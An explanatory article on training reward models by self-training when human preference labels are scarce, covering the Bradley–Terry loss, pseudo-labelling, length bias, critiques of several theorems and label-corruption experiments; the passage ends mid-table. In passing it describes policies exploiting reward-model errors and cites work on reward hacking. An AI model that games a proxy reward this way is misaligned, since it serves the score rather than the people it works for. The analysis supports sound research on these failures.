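# Self-training reward models when human preference labels are scarce

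## Reward models, scarce preference labels and self-training

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like an AI system's output. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, and the network learns to predict these choices. Collecting comparisons takes time and money, whereas a language model can generate new responses at very little cost. Several research groups have therefore turned to self-training. They train a first reward model on a small number of human comparisons, use it to label a much larger pool of unlabeled responses, and train it again on its own labels, often for several rounds. A decent first model can improve this way, but its labeling mistakes can also become training data.

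### What a reward model is for

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer to check against. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot are hard for a program to check. Developers usually handle such requests with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they have the language model, now called the policy, write responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

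No team of readers could keep up with the responses that such training produces, so the reward model scores them instead. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and using extra computation on an answer when a user requests it. The outputs can also be something other than text. In some of the work covered by *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), annotators compared trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in its environment.

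Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Training that pushes a policy hard towards high scores also pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates, so an error in the reward model can end up in the policy's behaviour.

### What a human comparison costs

Collecting preference labels carefully is slow. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each pair of responses independently. Each annotator chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or marked both responses invalid, and then wrote a sentence or two of justification. Annotators could search the web but could not use language models. The team assigned science questions to people with relevant degrees, code to people who had worked as software engineers, and other languages to fluent speakers. They then removed every pair that any annotator had marked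 invalid, kept the three judgments closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and the final dataset contains 40,476 pairs.

Estimates of the price of a human preference label vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts it at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with annotators spending ten seconds to five minutes on each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per example by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill, at least $60,000, by the 39,000 to 45,000 examples it produced. The professional annotators of *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes.

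Machine-made data is far cheaper than human comparisons on any of these estimates. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost at about one cent per helpfulness example and two cents per summarisation example when one language model wrote the text and both responses and another chose between them. A human comparison for helpfulness costs about 130 times as much. At the bottom of the Skywork range, the ratio falls to roughly ten. The machine price includes a label, so responses alone cost less.

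A new domain starts with no preference labels. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that users routinely bring prompts from outside a reward model's training domains, and that nobody can collect comparisons for every domain in advance. For expert tasks, labels are scarce because few people can judge the answers. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, paid ten licensed physicians $4 per instance to annotate. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decision-making, had six medical experts score 500 questions, trained a reward model on those scores, and used it to rate the remaining 15,500.

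Preference labels are especially scarce when a reward model is meant for one person. A model fitted to everybody's choices averages over their disagreements. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal reply and another who wants a casual one. A shared model scores both replies about the same and serves neither user. A personal reward model would avoid this, but it has to learn from that person's own comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) filtered PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participant feedback, down to 1,287 users, who had supplied an average of six dialogues each. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, contrast the scarcity of such feedback with the ready supply of responses, which anyone can generate without involving the user.

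### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which response won. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects wins to scores. Write x for the prompt, a and b for the two responses, and r(x, a) for the score that the reward model gives to a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is the margin, and a margin of zero gives a probability of one half. When a person has chosen a, the loss on that pair is

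−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

and training lowers the average of this loss over the labelled pairs.

Suppose the model scores response a at 1.2 and response b at 0.4. The margin is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator choosing a. If the annotator chose a, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose b, which had a predicted probability of only 31%, the loss is 1.17. The correction is also larger when the choice was less probable. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.31 in the first case, where training increases the margin, and 0.69 in the second, where training decreases it.

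Now add 100 to both scores. They become 101.2 and 100.4, the margin is still 0.8, and neither the probability nor the loss has changed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general statement in a line. Let c(x) be any constant that depends on the prompt alone. Then

[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The constant may differ from one prompt to the next. Comparisons therefore determine the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, but not the scores themselves. A response that scores 5 on one prompt may well be worse than a response that scores 2 on another, which is a problem for methods that label single responses.

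Some reward models compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one. He et al. mostly trained language models that read the prompt with both responses and output a probability for the letter A or B. They shuffled the order of the responses because position can affect the answer. A model of this type can represent preferences that scores can't, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x. It also needs a separate pass for each pair, so comparing every pair among four responses takes six passes, while a scoring model needs four. Another type, the generative reward model, writes its judgment as text, and both *GRAM-R²* (2025) and *ConsistRM* (2026) apply self-training to it.

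### The self-training loop

Self-training is much older than reward models. In 1965 Henry Scudder analysed pattern-recognition machines that learned from their own decisions instead of a teacher's, and in 1995 David Yarowsky used the approach to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, starting from a few seed examples. Dong-Hyun Lee applied it to deep neural networks in 2013, calling it pseudo-labelling, and others have since used it to learn rewards for robots and language models.

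In the version of He and colleagues, the loop runs as follows.

1. Train a reward model on the human-labelled pairs alone. This is the seed model.
2. Run the model over the unlabelled pool and record, for each pair, which response it rates higher. That record is a pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pseudo-labels in which the model has high confidence and set the others aside.
4. Retrain the model on the human labels and the selected pseudo-labels together.
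5. Go back to step 2 with the new model. Each pass through steps 2 to 4 is one round.

Implementations differ in how long a wrong label can remain in the training data. At the start of each round, He and colleagues discard all pseudo-labels and relabel the whole pool, so a later model can reverse an earlier label. *GRAM-R²* takes a new batch of unlabelled data in each round and merges the results with the existing data. Xu and colleagues replace the pseudo-labels each time and also restart the reward model from random values, so earlier mistakes can affect the new model only through the new labels, not through the old weights.

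The contents of the pool matter as much as the loop. In the simplest setting, the pool already contains pairs of responses that lack only preference labels, and the loop works unchanged. In a second setting, the pool has only one response per prompt, so a method has to label each response good or bad without comparing it to another. In a third, the researcher has only prompts, so the policy must write the responses before a model can label them. These responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy that the reward model will be used to train. They therefore resemble the responses the reward model will have to score later, but they also change whenever the policy changes. If one model both writes the responses and supplies the labels or rewards, this is called a self-rewarding loop.

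### Hard labels, soft labels and confidence

Take the pair with a 69% chance for a. A hard pseudo-label records that a wins and throws the 0.69 away. A soft pseudo-label keeps it as a target q, and with m for the margin the loss becomes

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m)).

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − q. If the model has just produced q itself, σ(m) equals q, so the slope is zero and training on the pair doesn't change the model. Soft labels become useful when they come from another source, such as a different model or several rounds combined. In *ConsistRM*, for example, the pseudo-label draws partly on an average of the labels from earlier iterations. A hard label always gives a nonzero slope. Here it is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, so training pushes the model towards certainty that a is the better response, whether or not it is.

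He and colleagues use hard labels but warn against keeping all of them, arguing that retraining on the whole pseudo-labelled pool would give a model that performs just like the previous one. This is an idealisation, but a model that reproduces all of its predecessor's choices does reproduce the wrong ones too. They therefore train only on pairs with a confidence above 0.8. For a Bradley–Terry model, that threshold corresponds to a margin of about 1.39, so it would exclude the pair in the example, which has a margin of 0.8. *DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, describes a similar rule that ignores pairs with predictions close to 0.5. A higher threshold lets in fewer wrong labels, but it also leaves fewer pairs, mostly ones that the model could already tell apart.

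All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 80% of the pairs to which it assigns 0.8, 90% of those to which it assigns 0.9, and so on. He et al. check this by plotting predicted against actual frequencies, which gives a diagonal line when calibration is perfect. An overconfident model that assigns 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time lets through three times as many mistakes as the threshold suggests. Plotting the curve requires human labels, which are scarce.

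A well-calibrated reward model can still make systematic errors, which recur on one recognisable kind of example. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its preferred response in each of 1,000 pairs and gets 100 of them wrong. Those 100 may have nothing in common, or they may all be pairs in which the longer response is worse. The calibration curve is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to detect the systematic error in the second.

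### How mistakes spread

Error propagation occurs when a wrong pseudo-label in one round makes the same mistake more likely in later rounds. Scattered wrong labels do limited harm because correct labels on similar pairs outweigh them, but systematic errors aren't offset in this way. If the seed model scores longer responses too highly, nearly all its pseudo-labels on the affected pairs favour the longer response. Because these labels are consistent, the next model learns the same bias. It then assigns higher probabilities to the same wrong choices, so more of them pass the threshold in the following round.

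*GRAM-R²* names learning from incorrect pseudo-labels as a principal challenge of self-training. He et al. consider the danger greatest when there are too few human labels to train a good seed model, and they think their confidence threshold largely contains it. That seems right for low-confidence mistakes, but the threshold doesn't filter out confident ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) lists other common remedies, including averaging a teacher model with its student and requiring consistent predictions. Some researchers also work on correcting biased or overconfident pseudo-labels directly.

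Drift occurs when a reward model's judgments as a whole move away from human judgments over several rounds of self-training. The model may grow more confident throughout, because each round trains it to agree with the previous round's labels. Detecting drift therefore requires comparing the model's judgments with human judgments.

### Reading the experiments

Many of the experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and a frozen reference model assign to response y given prompt x, and β is a constant. This expression acts as a score, so a policy can also label pairs. Best-of-N sampling, which *RM-Bench* (2024) uses to check reward models, generates N responses and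 keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

RewardBench is a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model earns a point each time it picks the chosen one, so random guessing scores about 50%. By 2025 the best models exceeded 95%. Wang and colleagues also found giveaways in the test set, such as mathematics items whose chosen and rejected responses format the answer differently. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor in which most items require picking the one correct response out of four, and scores fell by about 20 points on average. A gain on the original RewardBench is most informative for a model that starts well below the maximum score.

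Evidence about self-training includes mathematical proofs and experiments with deliberately corrupted labels. A proof can show that self-training must help, or must fail, under stated assumptions about the data and the errors, but human preferences may not meet those assumptions. In the experiments, researchers control the share of wrong labels and can measure how much damage it does, although random flips are less harmful than the mistakes of a real seed model.

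Withholding labels from an existing dataset gives the cleanest measure of what self-training gains, because researchers can count the wrong pseudo-labels directly and compare the model with one trained on all the human labels. However, the unlabelled pool usually comes from the same source as the labelled pairs, which is not the case in a new domain. When a policy generates the pairs, they have no human labels unless someone pays for them, and researchers often judge the method by how good the final policy is. That is closer to real use, but it makes the effect of better labels hard to separate from the effect of extra training. Long self-rewarding runs are best suited to detecting drift, provided that someone outside the loop keeps checking the judgments.

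## What mathematics shows about learning from one's own labels

The gradient, or slope, of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin m is

σ(m) − y,

the predicted probability minus the label y. It is zero for a model's own soft label, while the model's own hard label always widens the margin, whether or not that label is right.

### Training on every pseudo-label

He and colleagues' claim that retraining on the whole pseudo-labelled pool changes nothing is therefore exactly true for soft labels. With hard labels, if each pair's margin could move independently, every margin would grow and the model would become more confident, but none of its choices would change. In a real reward model, however, all pairs share the same weights, so a correction on one pair also moves the margins of others.

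Suppose a reward model's score is 1 × length + 0.2 × accuracy. In ten similar pairs, response a is 1 unit longer than b and 0.5 units less accurate, so the margin is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the model picks a. In an eleventh pair, a is 0.2 units shorter and 1.2 units more accurate, so the margin is −0.2 + 0.24 = 0.04 and the model narrowly picks a again. The model is then trained on these picks as hard labels. One gradient step on all eleven pairs, with a step size of 0.05, raises the weight on length to 1.14 and lowers the weight on accuracy to 0.16, because the ten similar pairs dominate the gradient. The eleventh margin drops to −0.04, so the model now picks b, contradicting its own pseudo-label.

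If training continues until the model fits all eleven labels, the eleventh choice flips back, but the weights will still have changed, and choices on new pairs may change with them. So the claim holds for soft labels, and for choices on the pool when the model fits every hard label, but not necessarily for new pairs or training that stops early. The change can be small in practice. In *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), adding unfiltered pseudo-labels to the training data of a reward model for summaries gave an accuracy of 70.2% on held-out human choices, against 70.9% without them.

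### When unlabelled examples help

Correct labels can override wrong ones if the model treats the pairs alike. Suppose every pair in a group has the same margin m towards the response that people prefer, and a fraction p of the labels are right. The average gradient is σ(m) − p, where σ(m) is the probability the model gives the preferred response, so training settles where σ(m) = p. With p = 0.8, the model gives the preferred response a probability of 80% and picks it on every pair, including those with wrong labels. With p = 0.1, it picks the wrong response on every pair.

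In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this kind of outvoting in classifiers, which sort examples into classes. A preference pair fits this setting if the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better". Two examples count as neighbours if small alterations of each can produce the same input. The alterations might be crops or slight distortions for photographs, and light rewordings for preference pairs.

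The central assumption is expansion. Take any set V of examples from one class i, as long as V is not too large. Its neighbourhood N(V) must be at least c times as probable as V itself, or else cover the whole class:

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}.

Wei and colleagues add a separation assumption, under which small alterations change the true class of only a small share μ of examples. The pseudo-labels must also be wrong on less than a third of each class, and c must exceed 3. The new classifier then minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often a small alteration changes its prediction. Under these conditions,

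new error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × pseudo-label error + [2c / (c − 1)] × μ.

With c = 6, μ = 0.5% and pseudo-labels that are wrong on 10% of each class, the new error is at most 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%, about half the original. As c falls towards 3, the first factor rises to 1 and the guaranteed improvement disappears.

The proof is a counting argument. Let V be the examples on which both the pseudo-label and the new classifier are wrong. Because V expands, it has many neighbours of the same class, and unless V is already small, the correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the examples in V. A classifier that treats neighbours alike must get those neighbours wrong too, so it contradicts more correct pseudo-labels than it reproduces wrong ones. Correcting the classifier on V would then lower the training objective, so V must be small when the objective is at its minimum.

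The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a convergence result for linear classifiers. Given a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled examples, self-training converges to the true classifier with fewer labelled examples than supervised training alone would need.

The theorem of Wei and colleagues gives self-training theoretical support, but it relies heavily on a consistency requirement that the basic loop doesn't include. Wei and colleagues also checked expansion on computer-generated images, where a slight distortion plausibly connects a misclassified image to a correctly classified one. Expansion may be weaker for preference pairs. Suppose a seed model is wrong whenever the shorter response is better. A light rewording leaves the shorter response shorter, so the neighbours of a mislabelled pair are mostly mislabelled too. The neighbourhood of the mistakes is then hardly larger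 than the set of mistakes itself, which puts c near 1. Padding the shorter response without changing which one people prefer would connect mislabelled pairs to correctly labelled ones, but a researcher would have to suspect the length bias to think of it.

### A length bias that passes the threshold

An invented example shows what happens to such a bias in the ordinary loop. In a pool of 10,000 pairs, the longer response is better in 8,000 and worse in 2,000. The seed model favors longer responses, so it correctly labels 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 70% overall. A confidence threshold then selects 4,000 pseudo-labels.

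| | Longer response better | Longer response worse | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Seed model right | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Pseudo-labels kept | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Kept labels right | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Next model right | 90% | 20% | 76% |

The usual measures don't show that nine in ten of the kept labels in the second group are wrong. That group supplies only a tenth of the kept labels but two-thirds of the mistakes among them, 360 out of 540. Overall, the threshold raised label accuracy from 70% to 86.5%, and if the model's average confidence on the kept pairs is also 86.5%, its calibration looks perfect.

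The confidence threshold even makes the second group's labels less accurate. In that group, 35% of the pseudo-labels it discards are correct (560 of 1,600), compared with 10% of those it keeps. When a model is confident because of a bias, selecting for confidence keeps the pairs on which the bias is strongest.

Suppose the next model is right on 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, and a test set drawn from the same pool would show an improvement, even though mistakes in the second group rise from 1,400 to 1,600. If this continued, accuracy would keep rising until the model always chose the longer response, which scores 80% on the pool.

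Human labels in the training mix offset some of this. If the seed data contained 1,000 correct human labels in the same proportions, 200 would come from the second group. Adding the 40 correct pseudo-labels gives 240, still fewer than the 360 wrong ones. Breaking even would take 320 human labels from that group, or 1,600 in all at the same proportions. Collecting labels only from the second group would reduce the total to 320, but this requires knowing that the group exists.

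### The West-of-N bound

Another way to get reliable pseudo-labels is to label only easy pairs. In West-of-N, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, and a base preference model trained on the existing labels picks the best and the worst. These two become a preference pair for training the next reward model. The gap in quality between them should be wide enough that even a mediocre preference model orders them correctly.

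Pace and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let P_θ be the preference probability from the base model and P* the true one, and assume that

|P_θ(a preferred to b) − P*(a preferred to b)| ≤ ε

for every prompt and every pair of responses. As N goes to infinity, people prefer the selected best response to the selected worst with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof takes three lines. The true probability for the selected pair is at most ε below the model's probability. The selected pair has the highest model probability of all pairs, so its model probability is at least as high as that of any other pair. And the model probability of that other pair is at most ε below its true probability. Chaining these gives

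P*(selected pair) ≥ P*(any other pair) − 2ε.

The bound is 1 − 2ε only if some pair has a true preference probability of 1. If people disagree so much that even the most lopsided pair splits 90 to 10, the bound is 0.9 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, that is 80% instead of 90%. The correction is modest, and it hardly matters for prompts where some possible responses are plainly terrible.

The assumption about every pair is much more restrictive, because it rules out clear mistakes by the base model. When ε = 0.1, if the base model picks the wrong response, its probability for the right one is below 0.5, so the true probability is below 0.6. The model can therefore be wrong only on pairs where fewer than 60% of people favour the better response. The seed model in the length example violates this assumption if people are unanimous on any pair it gets wrong. A wrong choice on such a pair means an error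 of at least 0.5, which makes 1 − 2ε zero or less.

A bound on the average error would not be enough, although it would be easier to believe and researchers can estimate the average from held-out labels. The model selects the response with the highest score, and a low average error can still include a few extreme errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 has an unusual feature that makes the model rate it above everything else, although people would rank it last. This barely affects the average error, but the chance that at least one response has the feature is 6% among 64 responses, 63% among 1,000, and nearly 100% among 10,000. The model selects such a response whenever one appears, so its chance of choosing wrongly approaches 100% as N goes to infinity, even though the theorem's guarantee is strongest in that limit.

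Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed the average-error case for best-of-N sampling, which uses the top half of the same selection. They measure a reward model's error by ε², its expected squared difference from the true reward over responses the policy writes. Their coverage number, C, is large when the policy rarely writes the desired responses. If an ideal policy always gives one particular response and the actual policy gives it one time in 100, C is 100. For any selection method, there is a case where the selected response falls short of the ideal one by at least ¼√(C · ε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, this minimum shortfall is 0.05, or 2.5 times the typical error. They also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value, because errors in the tail of the distribution dominate.

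Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a large N could exploit the base model's errors. They saw no downturn up to N = 64, but that result doesn't rule one out at larger N. Their theorem is a good reason to expect clean labels when the base model has no serious blind spots, but it doesn't establish whether a given base model has them.

### A proof that accuracy never falls

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) states a more sweeping theorem about repeated rounds. According to the theorem, if a loop keeps only confident pseudo-labels, accuracy never falls from one round to the next and the sequence of models converges.

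The theorem concerns single answers, each of which is truly good or bad, whereas the actual method retrains on pairs. It assumes that the seed model is right more than half the time and that, in every round, the confident labels are right with probability at least α, where α is greater than 0.5.

The proof is by induction. If the model in round t is right more than half the time, then by the second assumption its kept labels are too. Training on them improves performance on similar data and reinforces correct predictions. Huang, Fan and colleagues therefore conclude that accuracy in round t + 1 is at least as high as in round t.

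That last step doesn't follow, because the assumption compares the kept labels with a coin toss rather than with the current model. Suppose the current model is right on 70% of answers and its kept labels are right 60% of the time, as the assumptions allow. A new model that learns to match the labels' accuracy on all answers will be right 60% of the time, ten percentage points less than the current model.

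Requiring α to exceed the current accuracy does not repair the proof, because even α = 1 is not enough. Suppose the rule "long answers are good, short answers are bad" is true of 600 out of 1,000 answers, and the seed model is right on 700. Suppose also that the seed model keeps 200 labels, all correct and all on answers for which the rule holds. A new model that has learned only the rule fits all 200 labels but is right on only 600 answers. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60% because the kept answers were unrepresentative of the rest.

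The induction lacks a reason why learning from the kept examples should carry over to the others. In the theorem of Wei and colleagues, expansion and the consistency requirement provide that reason. The proof also has a smaller gap at the end. A sequence of accuracies that never falls and cannot exceed 1 converges, but the models may not, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

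In one experiment by Huang, Fan and colleagues, the second round of self-training lowered the reward model's accuracy, a result their proof was meant to rule out. They also write in their discussion that the method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis, which seems the fairer description. Self-training may well improve their reward models, but this proof doesn't establish that it must.

### Self-rewarding and the policy condition number

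Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simple self-rewarding loop in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model:

r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x).

In each round, the model writes two responses to each of n prompts. Training then fits a new model whose changes in log-probability from the old model match the difference between the two rewards.

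The main quantity in the analysis is the policy condition number. Write y*_t(x) for the response to prompt x that the model in round t considers most likely. The condition number is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of that response:

κ_t = E[1 / π_t(y*_t(x)|x)].

If the most likely response to every prompt has a probability of 0.25, κ is 4, and if that probability is 1, κ is 1. Long responses make κ very large. For example, if the most likely response has 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a probability of at most 0.9, the whole response has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, and κ is at least about 38,000.

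A large κ makes a single round unreliable. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. They prove that for any method there is a hard case in which the failure rate is at least of the order

√(κ_0 · log|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. If κ_0 log|Π| is about as large as n, failures remain common however clever the method.

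Repeated rounds are supposed to escape this limit. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite response a probability of at most 1 − δ is, up to constants and logarithms, no more than

[1 / (γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most probable response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most probable response and the second most probable. Because of the factor 1/√n, halving the bound takes four times as many samples per round. The term with κ_0 shrinks exponentially as T grows, which Fu and colleagues use to explain how self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

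The definition of c weakens that explanation considerably. It covers every round including round zero, so the starting model gives each favourite response a probability of at least c. This means κ_0 is at most 1/c and √κ_0 is at most 1/√c, so the term that decays is never larger than the term that stays. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and the largest possible κ_0, which is 100, the second bracket equals 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and never falls below 10. Iterating improves the bound by at most a factor of two. An unconfident starting model also keeps the bound larger in every later round, because it forces c to be small.

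A more basic problem is that nothing in the reward, the condition number or the definition of failure refers to a human judgment or a correct answer. The "optimal" response is whichever one the model finds most likely, so a model that became certain of a wrong answer to every prompt would count as a complete success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference, but they also present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem can't support that claim, because κ falls as the model grows more certain of an answer, whether the answer is biased or good.

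### What each round does to the probabilities

The update has an exact solution when the amount of data is unlimited. For a given prompt, the objective of Fu and colleagues is to choose the new distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y) log π_t(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_t(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises moving away from the old model. The probabilities must add up to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

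log π_t(y) − (1/β)[log π(y) − log π_t(y) + 1] − λ = 0.

Solving for log π(y) gives (1 + β) log π_t(y) plus a constant, and therefore

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1+β) / Σ_z π_t(z)^(1+β).

Each round raises every probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose β = 1 and the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and the right answer 0.40. Squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. The next two rounds take the wrong answer to 0.84 and then 0.96, while κ for this prompt improves from 1.67 to 1.04 over the three rounds. If the right answer starts at 0.60 instead, the same arithmetic takes it to 0.96. Raising both probabilities to a power greater than one increases the ratio of the larger to the smaller, so the answer that starts out ahead stays ahead.

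Setting β = 1 also avoids an inconsistency, because it is the only value at which two versions of the method agree. The stated objective gives a power of 1 + β, but the training loss and the proof use a penalty of β instead of 1/β, which gives a power of 1 + 1/β. The theorem requires β to be no larger than about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, that limits β to about 0.01, so the power in the proof's version is at least about 101. A single exact update would then turn probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 into near certainty.

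In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make a serious case for deliberately training a model to favor the responses it already considers most probable, which they call sharpening. They grant that sharpening can't create information the model lacks, but argue that a model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling fails to bring out. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be computationally intractable. Sharpening moves the work of that search into training, so that the model produces such responses directly. They found that one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions of mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. Drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable one also often beat the standard method of picking the most likely token at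 each step.

Sharpening is useful when the model's most likely answer is usually right. For example, a model might face 100 prompts with two possible answers each, and start by giving its top answer a probability of 0.60 on every prompt. If the top answer is right on 70 prompts, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rises from 54% to 68% after three rounds. If it is right on only 30, accuracy falls from 46% to 32%. More exactly, full sharpening, which makes the model always give its top answer, helps if that answer is right on a larger share of prompts than sampled answers already are. A model that gives its top answer a probability near 1 when it is right, and a much lower probability when it is wrong, can therefore lose accuracy even if its top answer is right on most prompts.

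The condition is often plausible for mathematics problems, because there are many ways to be wrong and correct solutions agree on the answer. It is less plausible for advice or a short story, where the most probable response may just be the most ordinary one. Using log-probability as the reward also creates a length bias. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is positive, so continuing a response can never raise its reward. Dividing by length is a common adjustment, but it changes the reward and therefore the derivation.

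Adding exploration does not correct a wrong leading answer either. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a closely related reward, the probability that a second sample gives the same answer, together with a term that pulls all the probabilities towards equality. With k possible answers and a pull weaker than 1/k, almost every starting point ends with one dominant answer, the one that was most probable initially. A pull stronger than k/(4(k − 1)) makes all answers equally likely. For ten answers these boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28, and between them the outcome depends on how far ahead the leading answer already is. The paper also proves that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, where a person or an automatic checker might still find it, but making that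 answer the most probable requires a signal that distinguishes it from the others.

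## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

Researchers can measure how much wrong labels harm a reward model by corrupting a known share of the labels in a set of preference pairs, training the model on the result, and testing it on pairs whose labels they left alone. The prompts, responses and training settings stay the same, so apart from chance variation between training runs, any change in accuracy comes from the labels. The effect of wrong labels is hard to isolate in self-training, because each round changes the number and mix of examples as well as the share of wrong labels.

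*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) corrupts labels in the usual way, by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs drawn at random. The original labels also contain errors, so a "0% corrupted" dataset still has some wrong labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program to look for suspicious labels in several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer but 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons, though many of the flagged labels may reflect real disagreement between people.

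### Random flips

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests reward models trained on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped. DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy until 30% of the labels were wrong, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average margin between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved it for DeBERTa, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger Gemma-2-2B. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had already found a similar pattern across several datasets, with reward models fairly robust to 30% flipped labels even though the noise changed their confidence.

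The arithmetic of random flips explains this. Suppose people choose response a with probability p, and a random share ε of the labels is then flipped. The share of labels that favour a becomes

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the flips shrink the majority without reversing it. With enough data, the model still picks the response that most people prefer. If everyone prefers a, flipping 10% of the labels gives a margin of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and flipping 30% gives log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. In practice, accuracy falls somewhat because a smaller majority takes more examples to detect.

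For self-training, this means that random mistakes by human annotators would mostly starve the loop. A seed model that accurately fits labels with 30% random flips never assigns a probability above 0.7, so with a confidence threshold of 0.8 it would contribute no pseudo-labels at all. (A seed model that has memorised a small dataset can be far more confident than that.)

When half the labels are flipped, they carry no information. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a model trained on such labels still ranked responses by length. A seed model trained on very few labels might have similar default tendencies, and its pseudo-labels would then repeat them across the whole unlabeled pool.

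### What the "systematic shift" shifted

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested a kind of noise that sounds closer to a seed model's mistakes. They used HelpSteer2, in which annotators grade each comparison from −3 to +3. The sign gives the better response, the size gives the strength of the preference, and 0 is a tie. Their reward model learns thresholds that divide the possible margins into seven intervals, one for each grade. With m for the margin, the probability of a grade is

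P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − m) − σ(lower threshold − m).

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on labels with two kinds of corruption. In "systematic shift" noise, each corrupted label moves by one grade. In random noise, each corrupted label is replaced by a grade drawn uniformly from all seven. The last column of the table follows from that rule and counts only labels that originally named a winner.

| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted by one grade | RewardBench, random grade | Preferences reversed by random grades |
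|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
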